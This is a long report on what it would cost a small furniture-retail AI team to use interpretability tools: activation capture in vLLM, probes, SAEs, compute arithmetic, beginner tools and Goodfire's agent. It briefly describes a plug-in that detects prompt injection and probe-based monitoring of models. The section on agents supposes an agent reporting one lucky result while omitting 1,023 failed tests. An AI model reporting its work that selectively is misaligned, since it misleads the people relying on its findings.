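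Engines also record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it to save the time of issuing each instruction again. Nvidia calls such a recording a CUDA graph. The usual way to read an activation is with a hook, a small piece of Python code that runs when the model reaches a given layer. An ordinary hook doesn't run during a replay, because the replay repeats only the recorded GPU operations. An engine that caches its work and reuses it on a repeated prompt may also skip the computation that a monitor was meant to read.

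Hooks can only read values that the GPU stores. Modern engines compute attention with fused programs that don't write the full attention scores to memory, so hooks can't read them. Reading values can also change the model's output slightly. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that most of their reading points left a small Qwen model's output identical to the last bit. Reading two of the inputs to attention changed the output a little, because it stopped the compiler from merging two steps.

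Finally, hidden states take up a lot of space. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms gives an example with 8,000 tokens, four layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, a single request produces 268 megabytes of data, though its text would fill only a few dozen kilobytes. An engine will be slow if it waits for this data to reach a disk before continuing.

### What vLLM can do by itself

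Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had a built-in way to save hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Its developers built it mainly for speculative decoding, not interpretability. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The guesses improve if the draft model can use the large model's hidden states, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The new feature sets up a fake draft model that predicts nothing and stores the hidden states it receives for export. The developers kept the feature when they replaced a central part of the engine, according to the *v0.29.0* release notes from September 2026.

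vLLM natively supports reading activations, with limits. The user can choose which layers to read, but the feature doesn't capture attention or steer the model. Schmitt-Ulms says it saves hidden states only for the tokens in the prompt, not for those the model generates. According to vLLM's manual, it also requires the user to turn off the splitting of long prompts.

The five could work around the prompt-only limit by letting the assistant finish its draft reply, then sending the whole conversation back to the model as a prompt and asking for one more token. vLLM would then save the hidden states for every token of the reply. Goodfire used the same approach for Kimi, collecting activations from finished texts, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one. This would fit the five's plan to hold each reply until a check had finished. To stop the model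 halfway through a sentence, or to steer it, they would need the plug-ins described below.

### Three plug-ins

vLLM-Lens, which the UK government publishes, installs with one command and works with Inspect, the evaluation framework. It can read activations, steer, and run activation oracles (the models that answer questions about activations), all on the same batch of requests. Its developers timed it on 1,000 replies from OPT-30B, an older open-weight model, while saving one layer's activations on a single GPU. It was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers, almost 11 times as fast as nnsight's existing version for vLLM and about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. They ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned it, and they noted that a forthcoming version of nnsight was about as fast on one GPU.

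A speed-up of that size matters for millions of live messages or a very large model. The five would hardly notice whether collecting activations for 300 test conversations took one minute or ten. vLLM-Lens is faster, but it gives access only to the main stream of activations between layers, and anyone who wants more has to edit its code.

IBM's plug-in, vLLM Hook, began when David Cox, an IBM research executive, asked his colleagues whether their techniques worked on vLLM (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). The plug-in can save hidden states and the inputs to attention, and it can steer the model. The November 2026 version keeps CUDA graphs on by default.

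One of the plug-in's examples detects prompt injection, where text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. It measures how much attention the model pays to its original instructions, and a low score suggests that the model is following other ones. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM.hook* that this check increased a test's running time from 1.06 to 1.07 seconds, while a second call to a language model increased it to 1.15. A shopper wouldn't notice the 0.08-second difference, so the saving mostly matters to companies with heavy traffic.

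The example's configuration file for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads to watch. Somebody had to find those heads by experiment, and a different model needs a different list. Ko and colleagues state that finding the heads is outside the project's scope, so the plug-in's users have to do it themselves.

DMI, from the University of Maryland, reads the most data. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, DMI captures about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's own feature saving, including data from while the model is writing. DMI first copies the data to a separate area of GPU memory, then moves it off the GPU in the background. If data builds up faster than the connection can carry it, the user decides whether the model waits or the software skips some requests. Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 6% under moderate live traffic.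 DMI took 11,000 lines of code, which helps explain why product teams don't write their own.

| Tool | What it reads | Can it steer? | Main limit for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own feature | Hidden states, prompt tokens only | No | Needs a second pass to cover replies |
| vLLM-Lens | Hidden states | Yes | Other internals need changes to its code |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states and inputs to attention | Yes | The user must find the right layers or heads |
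| DMI | Nearly everything the engine stores | Not yet | A research preview for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models, according to ProjectDMX's *DMI* |

Ko and Chen estimate that vLLM's built-in feature supports only 12% of the methods in more than 600 research papers. That estimate reflects what researchers publish rather than what a product team needs, and a plain probe needs only hidden states. The plug-ins can also break when vLLM changes, which happens frequently. Version 0.29.0 alone contained 594 changes from 277 contributors. A team that only wants to run a probe has good reason to use the built-in feature, which vLLM's developers have to maintain.

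Yu and colleagues argue that poor infrastructure, not a lack of demand, explains why so few people read internal states in real time. vLLM's developers seem to see less demand, since Schmitt-Ulms writes that most deployments have no need for hidden states. Neither side gives usage figures. IBM's *vLLM.hook* had 154 stars in August 2026, which doesn't suggest strong demand, though the tool was only months old. If poor infrastructure was the main obstacle, use should rise noticeably now that several tools remove it.

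### The arithmetic for a small model

Suppose the five choose an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and whose activations at each layer are lists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card.

A linear probe that answers yes or no has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and one constant, so it has 4,097 parameters. An SAE with 32,768 features needs one matrix to compute the features and another to rebuild the activations:

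2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 268 million parameters

That is about 65,000 times as many as the probe has, and fitting them takes far more text. One token's activations at one layer take up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, so saving a billion tokens' activations takes 8.2 terabytes for one layer and 262 terabytes for all 32. A team can avoid most of this storage by training the SAE while the model runs and discarding the activations after use, but then it has to run the model again for every new SAE.

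The probe's data is small in comparison. If the five label 2,000 chats and save the activations at one token in each, they need 16 megabytes of storage. Saving the activations at every token, at 2,000 tokens per chat, would take 33 gigabytes, which still fits on a laptop.

As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, or 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model here. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical peak of almost a thousand trillion operations a second. If the software achieves 10–40% of that, the GPU can run the model on roughly 6,000 to 25,000 tokens a second. Training the SAE takes about six operations per SAE parameter for each token, or 1.6 billion, so most of the computation goes into running the language model to produce the activations.

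GPU rental prices vary between providers and change often. The table assumes $3 per GPU per hour, and a reader with a current quote can scale the costs to match.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Save activations for 2,000 labelled chats and train a probe | less than 0.2 | less than $1 |
| Check a week's 3,000 chats in one batch | less than 0.3 | less than $1 |
| Process a billion tokens and train one SAE | 12 to 49 | about $40 to $150 |
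| Keep the 8-billion-parameter model running for a month | 720 | $2,160 |
| Keep a trillion-parameter model running on eight GPUs for a month | 5,760 | $17,280 |

These figures exclude failed runs, storage and wages, but a single SAE for a small model still costs surprisingly little. It is also uncertain how much training text an SAE needs. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, which would cut the cost to a few dollars. Google DeepMind used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. People also seldom train just one SAE, because they have to try several layers and settings to find one that works.

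Goodfire's work on Kimi shows how these requirements grow with the size of the model. It collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up 33 terabytes after compression. The run took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, which comes to $1,440 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Many small companies could afford that, but far fewer could have modified the inference engine to collect activations this quickly. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken most of a week on the same machines.

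The largest regular cost in the table is keeping a model running. The furniture company's 3,000 chats a week add up to 6 million tokens, which would cost about $6 through an API that charged a dollar per million tokens. A GPU running around the clock costs $504 a week, regardless of traffic. A small company with little traffic therefore pays heavily to run its own model, even though using interpretability tools on it adds almost nothing to the cost.

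The team can avoid most of this by checking chats weekly instead of live. It could run the probe over the whole week's chats on a rented GPU in about a quarter of an hour and list the replies that contain an address. The team would learn about leaks some days late, which is too late to protect the affected customer but early enough to find the faulty instruction. It would need a GPU available at all times only if the probe had to block a reply before the shopper saw it.

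### Ready-made SAEs

A team that wants an SAE may be able to download one. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, with SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to train them, more than 2,000 times the 8.2 terabytes in the example above. Researchers at Fudan University have released Llama Scope, which has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, half of them with 32,768 features. An SAE of that size takes up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits, and applying it to each token takes far less computation than running the model.

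Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from both collections in their study of probes, so their mostly disappointing results apply directly to the ones a small team would download.

An SAE works for one layer of one model. If the five move to a newer model, they have to find or train another SAE, and new open-weight models appear much faster than SAEs for them. The SAEs in both collections were trained mainly on base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, and on general text. They may describe a chat model's activations less accurately, and the company's own preference tuning could make the match worse. The five can check this by running a few hundred of their chats through the model and comparing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions. If the error is much larger than on ordinary text, they have little reason to trust the features.

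### Borrowing a university's computers

NDIF keeps large models loaded on the GPUs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that the US National Science Foundation helps fund. A researcher writes an experiment with nnsight on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on the model and returns the results. Many people can share one copy of a model because an experiment may take only a fraction of a second. The service is free, and NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models among those available.

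NDIF reserves the publicly funded computers for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Its conditions don't mention companies. A start-up that studies its leaks with a US university might qualify, but one that wants to screen its customers' messages almost certainly wouldn't. Sending real order records to a shared research machine would also be unwise. nnsight itself has no such restriction, so a company anywhere can run it on its own hardware.

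A European counterpart, eDIF, ran a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany in May and June 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 people applied and 16 researchers were chosen, all from academic institutions. The selection criteria were a European affiliation, a research focus on mechanistic interpretability and a need for heavy computing. A team building a furniture assistant would fail at least one of these. Users liked the service and rated its ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, but activations were slow to download, as expected from the storage arithmetic.

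The pilot's cluster had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Heithoff and colleagues assigned two to a model with 8 billion parameters and five to one with 70 billion, so the cluster could hold one of each with one GPU left over. The smaller model's weights would have fitted on one GPU, but experiments also need memory, and the system couldn't share a GPU between models.

Some public programmes admit companies. The NAIRR Pilot, a US government scheme that shares AI computing resources, accepted proposals from start-ups and small businesses with federal grants in its 2024 call, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants had to be based in the US and submit a proposal of up to three pages justifying the computing time they requested. A company without a federal grant would do better to pay for a probe itself, since one costs only a few dollars.

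### What compute rules out

Compute limits rule out few interpretability methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Feature attribution with 100 runs on a 2,000-token prompt takes about half a minute. A probe costs less than a few dollars. Computing a steering vector takes about as much compute as collecting a probe's data, and applying the vector adds almost none.

Even circuit analysis is feasible at this size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, which gives about 540,000 connections between components. Testing every connection separately on a 2,000-token prompt requires processing about a billion tokens, the same as for the SAE. Software for such experiments runs more slowly than a serving engine, so this might cost several hundred dollars per prompt. The gradient shortcut takes only a few seconds of computing, but it only estimates each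 connection's effect.

Compute costs do rule out some work for small teams. A company of five is unlikely to pay $17,280 a month to host a trillion-parameter model so it can monitor the model's internal state, unless its customers already pay for that model to run. It couldn't build anything like Gemma Scope either. Fitting a new lens to a very large model is borderline, since the 592 GPU-hours that Fireworks AI used for Kimi K3 would cost about $1,800. Training a natural language autoencoder means training two language models, which would probably cost much more than training a probe or a single SAE, so a small team would have to use a published one.

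## Expertise: learning it, hiring it or buying it

The furniture company could run most interpretability methods on a small open-weight model for a few dollars of GPU time, but somebody there would have to know how to run a method, choose one that suits the question, and judge whether the result is true. Software now automates most of the steps in running a method, but it helps much less with judging the result.

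### Looking for the guilty attention head

One of the company's two programmers looks for the part of the model that causes the leaks. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words. She writes a script that switches off one head at a time and reruns the 300 test conversations. Six conversations leak an address when every head is on, but only one does when a particular head is off.

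Running this experiment takes a free library and a loop, and an AI coding assistant could write the script in minutes. But it was probably the wrong experiment to choose, because the script can find only causes inside the model, and the most likely cause is a careless instruction or an order record with too much information. Deleting lines from the prompt one at a time would have been quicker, but the team would not have learned that from the library.

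She also has to judge whether the head matters. The model picks its words partly at random, so the number of leaks varies from run to run. If the true leak rate is 2%, a test of a head that has nothing to do with addresses still has about a 1.7% chance of showing one leak or none in 300 conversations. She tried 1,024 heads, so about 17 should do this well by chance, and the script's output doesn't distinguish them from a head that really causes leaks.

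If she retested the 17 lucky heads on 300 new conversations, probably none would do as well. But she has to know to run this second test. Even a head that passes it may not be specific to addresses. Switching it off might stop the model from copying anything out of an order record, including the delivery date the shopper asked for.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

Larger organisations can spread these skills over several people. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, transport and social media. They distinguished three roles. Model builders design and train a model. Model breakers check whether it behaves sensibly, often using their knowledge of the subject rather than of machine learning. Model consumers use its output.

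Much of the interpretability work that Hong and colleagues describe consists of coworkers comparing their ideas of how a model works, from planning until after release. Explanations helped them trust both the model and each other. A loan officer, for example, may see at once that a credit score rests on an absurd reason, even if she couldn't have computed the explanation herself.

The interviews cover companies that built their own models, in the period before most product teams worked with chatbots. All the interviewees worked in teams of data scientists and engineers, and 17 of the 22 called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers recruited them through acquaintances and referrals, and their table of interviewees gives each company's field but not its size.

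At the furniture company, the programmer who builds the assistant is also most likely to test it. The colleague who handles complaints from shops would be good at finding its mistakes, because she knows when a reply should include an address. She could spot a nonsensical explanation if it pointed to words in the prompt, but not if it was about attention heads.

### Experts who stay intermediate

Learning the skills once may not be enough for a team, judging by *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical trouble with interpretability methods. They struggled to formulate the problem, depended on other people in their investigations, and lacked a standard way of working across the company.

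The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular help inside the tools they were using. Seven people at one company can't establish a general rule, but the idea fits how quickly the field changes. Somebody who mastered LIME in 2020 would have had to learn sparse autoencoders from scratch, and later do the same for models that describe activations in words. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Kaur and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools.

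A small team would probably find it harder to keep up. The 18 practitioners had colleagues to ask, but the furniture company's programmer has only one, and neither of them knows much about attention heads.

Hiring a specialist would help with all three skills, but a company of five would be adding a sixth person who might have a few weeks of interpretability work a year. It would make more sense to hire an engineer who has some experience with these methods and would spend most of their time on the product. The four people from small firms and start-ups whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed roughly fit this description. A team with no experience of these methods would also have trouble judging a candidate's answers, so it might mistake confidence for skill.

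### What thirteen philosophers could and couldn't do

Some researchers have tried to make the methods easier instead. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) began with a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer into words as if that layer were the last one. They worked through a tutorial in a programming notebook, then tried a question of their own.

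Ten students finished, and nine found signs of something interesting. One, curious about gender stereotypes, gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model in general from this. Another student produced more graphs than there was time to look at.

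The students could run the method with help, and they made real observations, but they struggled to design an experiment that would show whether an observation held beyond one prompt. Several also had no independent basis for trusting the logit lens, and said they trusted it because of their dealings with the people running the workshop, whom a small product team wouldn't have available.

### PatchLens

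Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, which runs in a web browser and needs no programming. It shows a grid of words, with a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each layer. To test whether an activation matters, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. In their example, dragging a single activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

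To evaluate it, they recruited people with no formal AI background through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and analysed results from 61 of them. They randomly assigned 32 of the 61 to use PatchLens and 29 to use Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model works. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

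| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in test scores could be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which is consistent with a real advantage for Transformer Explainer but rules out more than a tiny one for PatchLens. One question also used a term that only Transformer Explainer taught, and excluding that question narrows the gap to 0.91. The self-ratings differ by even less, relative to their uncertainty, but the PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher despite scoring lower, which is a little concerning.

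PatchLens users experimented far more, though partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt and its tutorial suggests trying new ones. They also found the work less demanding, but they gave PatchLens an average usability rating of 59 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68.

The test covered only what both tools could teach, so it didn't measure whether anyone could interpret the result of dragging an activation. One participant spent a long time on that feature and didn't think it had worked. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a swap that leaves the output unchanged is informative to a researcher, but a learner can't distinguish that result from the effect of a badly written prompt or a broken tool. In an earlier trial with ten students, the tool was sometimes at fault. A bug in how PatchLens handled stray spaces produced misleading results, and two students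 lost confidence in it.

### ELIA

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that uses one AI model to explain analyses of another. ELIA examines how the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 processes a prompt. It can score the influence of each input word, compare the prompt with known kinds of task, or trace a circuit. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then describes the resulting charts in English or German.

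Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three parts. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Scores had no statistically significant relationship with prior experience of language models, and Eidt and Feldhus conclude from this that the AI explanations helped close the knowledge gap.

That conclusion is too strong. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, so the questions may have been too easy to show a difference, and the paper reports no comparison group that used ELIA without the explanations. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result is still compatible with a substantial effect of experience. The students also frequently relied on the person running the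 session for context, as the philosophers had.

ELIA goes further than most tools to help with judgement, because it checks its own explanations. Qwen breaks the text into claims, and the software compares them with the underlying data. If a claim is too vague to compare directly, the software queries Qwen again about it. Across all the analyses, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed.

However, some of these checks are weaker than the label "verified" suggests. In one example, the explanation is that the word "of" helped connect "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model correctly answered "Paris". ELIA marks this as verified because "of" had an average influence score of 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score shows only that the word had some influence by that measure, not that it connected the two words or made the answer correct.

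Another claim, about what the model's early layers do, passed because it matched the general principle that early layers handle grammar and basic patterns, so it would have passed even if this model's early layers had done something else. A student who saw a page of verified claims would reasonably think the software had checked more than it had.

### MURANO

MURANO is for people who can already program. Researchers often combine several interpretability libraries, each with its own names and data formats, and write code to pass results between them. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) replaces this work with a pipeline of ready-made steps, such as recording activations, finding the components that matter and changing them. Before each step, the software checks that the inputs it needs exist and have the declared type. For one experiment, the core code took 10 statements with MURANO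 and 14 with nnsight.

Makou and colleagues tested the software by repeating published experiments, and they don't claim that shorter code makes it easier to use. One of their results illustrates what a pipeline leaves to its user. They gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the missing last word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name. Makou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an altered sentence, and replacing those three had the most harmful effects.

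They then replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages. The model's preference for the right name should have fallen sharply, but it rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. MURANO had run both experiments without errors, but neither result was enough to explain the other. A beginner might decide that the heads don't matter after all, or that something is broken. Someone who knew the earlier research would think of the "backup" heads it describes, which can take over when the main ones stop working.

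### Paying Goodfire for people, or for an agent

A company can also buy expertise. Goodfire's staffed engagements, which can cost seven figures, provide all three skills, because the engineers who run the experiments can also tell the customer what to believe. Ember, the API that Goodfire launched in late 2024, let developers find and adjust SAE features in open-weight Llama models without running the models themselves, but they still had to decide which features mattered and whether a change had worked.

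In 2026 Goodfire launched Silico, which The Cognitive Revolution describes as a former internal tool that handles GPU clusters, experiments and validation. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent in Silico that plans and runs experiments, returns results and learns over time. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a macOS version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that a team can run on its own infrastructure.

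At launch, the enterprise version cost $1,000 per seat per month. If the furniture company bought seats for both programmers and the founder, it would pay:

3 seats × $1,000 × 12 months = $36,000 a year

That is more than the $26,280 cost of running an 8-billion-parameter model all year at $3 per GPU-hour, and a team that runs Silico on its own infrastructure would presumably also have to pay for the GPUs. The Cognitive Revolution calls Silico two orders of magnitude cheaper than a staffed engagement. Compared with a $1 million engagement, one seat for a year is about 83 times cheaper and three seats are about 28 times cheaper. These comparisons overstate Silico's advantage, though, because the engagement includes experienced people.

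The launch price may also be out of date. In September 2026, the menu on Goodfire's website had entries for Silico and for pricing. By November, the menu above a new research article listed products for language models and life sciences and had a button for contacting the company, but it included neither Silico nor pricing. Ember was on neither menu, so a small team would need to ask whether Goodfire still offers it to new customers before planning to build on it. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* leave the details of each purchase to an order form, so a customer's actual price could differ from the published one.

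Goodfire doesn't seem to be aiming mainly at small applied teams. On its Silico page, it invites enquiries from companies that train or fine-tune models, and offers to diagnose problems such as undertraining. A company that only writes prompts for another company's model has little use for this service.

Depending on one supplier is risky too. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. A new owner might keep Goodfire's Silico, change it or stop selling it to outsiders.

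### Can an agent replace the expert?

There's a strong case that agents make these tools easier for small teams to use. An agent can write the code, fix it when a library changes, and read the hundreds of graphs that overwhelmed the philosophy student. It can also help a team choose what to try first. If the programmer asked a good agent why her assistant leaks addresses, it might well suggest deleting lines from the prompt before changing the attention heads. It could also recheck a promising result on new conversations, and it would cost far less than a specialist.

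But the agent may hide the problem instead of solving it. An agent could test all 1,024 heads overnight and report on the one that cut leaks from six to one. If the report left out the other 1,023 tests, the programmer would be less likely to notice the problem than if she had written the loop herself. She could ask the agent to check for lucky results, but only if she knew they were a risk. A second agent reviewing the first one's work would catch some mistakes, though both might miss the same ones, much as Qwen accepted its own claim about what the early layers do.

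Some of the better evidence on agents comes from Goodfire's own researchers. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on individual neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of what each one responds to. The researchers then measured how well another model could predict a neuron's behaviour from its description.

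Given only the description, the other model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

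These tests are good because a wrong description leads to wrong predictions, which anyone can count. But random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would probably still score well when compared against random text, which seldom mentions either.

The results also depended on researchers who knew how to design the tests. The findings show that agents can do useful interpretability work when experts have set a narrow task with measurable answers, but not how often an agent is right when a novice asks an open question, such as why an assistant leaks addresses. People also still do some of this work, and even a company with far more expertise than any small team wanted outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November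 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will work on site to evaluate OpenAI models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

The five can check an agent's suggested fix as they would a hint from a lens, by making the change and counting the leaks. They could also test the agent before relying on it. They would plant a cause in one copy of the assistant, such as a line deep in the instructions that tells it to confirm delivery details, and ask the agent why that copy leaks. Then they would give the agent two batches of replies from identical copies, with more leaks in one batch by chance, and ask it to explain the difference. The right answer is that the difference may be due to chance. An agent that confidently names a cause anyway will probably do the same with real leaks.

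Passing such a test would help the five decide whether to act on the agent's suggestions, but it wouldn't prove that the agent could find a subtler cause, since they can plant only causes they've thought of. If a shop demanded a written account of why the assistant had given out a customer's address, a pass wouldn't be enough, because the five would be vouching for an explanation that none of them could check.

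## Incentives: when looking inside a model is worth a small team's time

Suppose the five had access to a model's activations, the hardware to compute them and an agent that passed their tests. They would still have to decide whether to spend a week on the inside of the model when they could spend it on something else. The strongest argument against doing so has three premises:

1. A small team answers for what its product does.
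2. The team can test what the product does from outside.
3. Methods that look inside the model add little to those tests.

If all three premises hold, the five should spend the week writing more test conversations. Shoppers never see the model's activations, and shops that cancel their contracts do so because of its replies. The premises are all roughly true of the furniture company, but each has exceptions.

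### Seventeen interviews outside Big Tech

The first premise holds only if a failure harms the team. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found that some companies expect their users to deal with failures instead. They interviewed 17 people who used machine learning at work or directed its use, including engineers, analysts, technical leaders and an investor. The smallest firms had fewer than 15 employees, and the largest had around 100 engineers. The sample also included a city's analytics office and at least two publicly listed companies, so only part of it resembles a small applied team.

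Five interviewees thought a biased model could still be safe because a person would make the final decision. One of them, at an early-stage healthcare diagnostics company, called its model's blind spots "low risk" because a bad outcome meant "a $300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure". Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not consider that low risk. They found the interviewees' reliance on a human decision-maker troubling, since earlier research had shown that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

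The furniture company could do something similar by adding a line to its contract that makes the shops responsible for checking replies. It would then have less reason to look inside the model or to test it. The amount a small company can lose is also limited. If the five have $200,000 in the bank, a leak that does $5 million of harm costs them about as much as one that does $200,000, because either could bankrupt them.

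Lack of money affected how these companies built and tested their models. One start-up trained a model on videos, mostly of dogs, and retrained it whenever it collected more. Performance sometimes dropped unpredictably after retraining. A common remedy is to train several versions on the same data and keep the best, but only the most technology-focused company in the study did this. The start-up couldn't afford to, so it added new and more varied data only when users' needs required it. It could afford to store old versions of its models and data only because it had won free credits from Google Cloud.

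Pressure from investors can also discourage a team from using more varied data. Two interviewees, one of whom invests in such start-ups, said teams frequently use a model's accuracy to appease investors. A team that has to show investors rising accuracy has a reason to leave out difficult examples that would lower it. Two other interviewees said machine learning itself is sometimes just a way to attract investment.

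Several companies wanted to invest in explaining their models but found it too expensive, especially since the tools seemed "researchy". Five people found it enough to study example inputs and outputs. At a shopping start-up, the team adjusted a recommendation model to win more clicks, and it began suggesting blurry pictures and strange content. The fault was plain from the outputs, and the team responded with stricter tests of outputs. This supports the argument for testing models without looking inside them, although the five people came from only four organisations, two of them large and publicly listed.

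However, the outside tests in the study were often weak. Most of the companies relied on hand-picked cases, which one interviewee called "weak but useful", and nobody had an effective way to test for fairness. Such a team would probably find more faults in its first week of better testing than in its first week of studying activations. So the argument's conclusion can be right for a small team even if the team's tests are poor.

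### What has changed since 2021

Most product teams now write prompts for a model somebody else trained instead of training their own. They face the dog-video start-up's problem in a different form, because the model changes when its provider updates it. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees had already stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong.

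Testing a model from the outside has also become much cheaper. The five can rerun their 300 conversations for less than a dollar. Yet most of the young companies in the accelerator survey had low confidence in how they evaluated their products. Somebody still has to write the tests and decide what counts as a failure.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, covering fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanation. Before 2022, people usually improvised their interpretability work. Since 2023, studies have more often found organisations that plan for it and adapt SHAP and LIME to the people who will read the results. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

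The improvements may not extend to small teams, because many depend on specialised jobs, such as AI ethics specialist, that a company of five can't fill. They are also based mostly on what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only three involved questioning people as they worked and two used controlled experiments.

### Failures that tests miss

The second premise is weakest for rare failures. Suppose the assistant leaks an address in one conversation in 10,000. At 3,000 conversations a week, it would leak about 16 addresses a year, but the company would have only a 3% chance of seeing a leak in its 300 test conversations. The five-person team would need to test about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

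Running 30,000 test conversations would cost about $60 for the assistant's side, at 2,000 tokens each and a dollar per million tokens, and another model could play the shoppers. The hard part is making the tests resemble the real conversations that go wrong. If the assistant leaks an address only when a shopper pastes in an email from a courier, 30,000 conversations without such an email won't reveal the leak.

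The five can improve their chances by testing what worries them most, since a stranger who tries hard to get an address should succeed more often than an ordinary shopper who isn't trying. But someone still has to think of testing the courier's email.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove this problem, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can also fail on a kind of message nobody thought of. Checking live conversations would help more, because real shoppers do paste in emails. But a guardrail or an LLM judge can do this by reading the text, so rare failures are a reason to use a probe only if it monitors better or costs less.

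### The cost of checking every message

For a large provider, probes can be far cheaper than language models for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring for Google's models, reports probes that outperformed language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide.

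A probe would save the furniture company at most $6 a week. That is the cost of having an LLM judge read all 3,000 weekly chats, or 6 million tokens, at the same price as before. If the team uses a closed model, it would also need a sidecar, on a GPU that costs about $504 a week. The judge would cost that much only at about 252,000 chats a week, or 84 times the company's traffic.

A team that already runs its own open-weight model has a better reason to use probes, because it computes the activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes need about a million times less compute than comparable language models, assuming the activations are already computed. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could do substantial harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used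 training examples from GPT-4o and tested the probes mostly on data from people.

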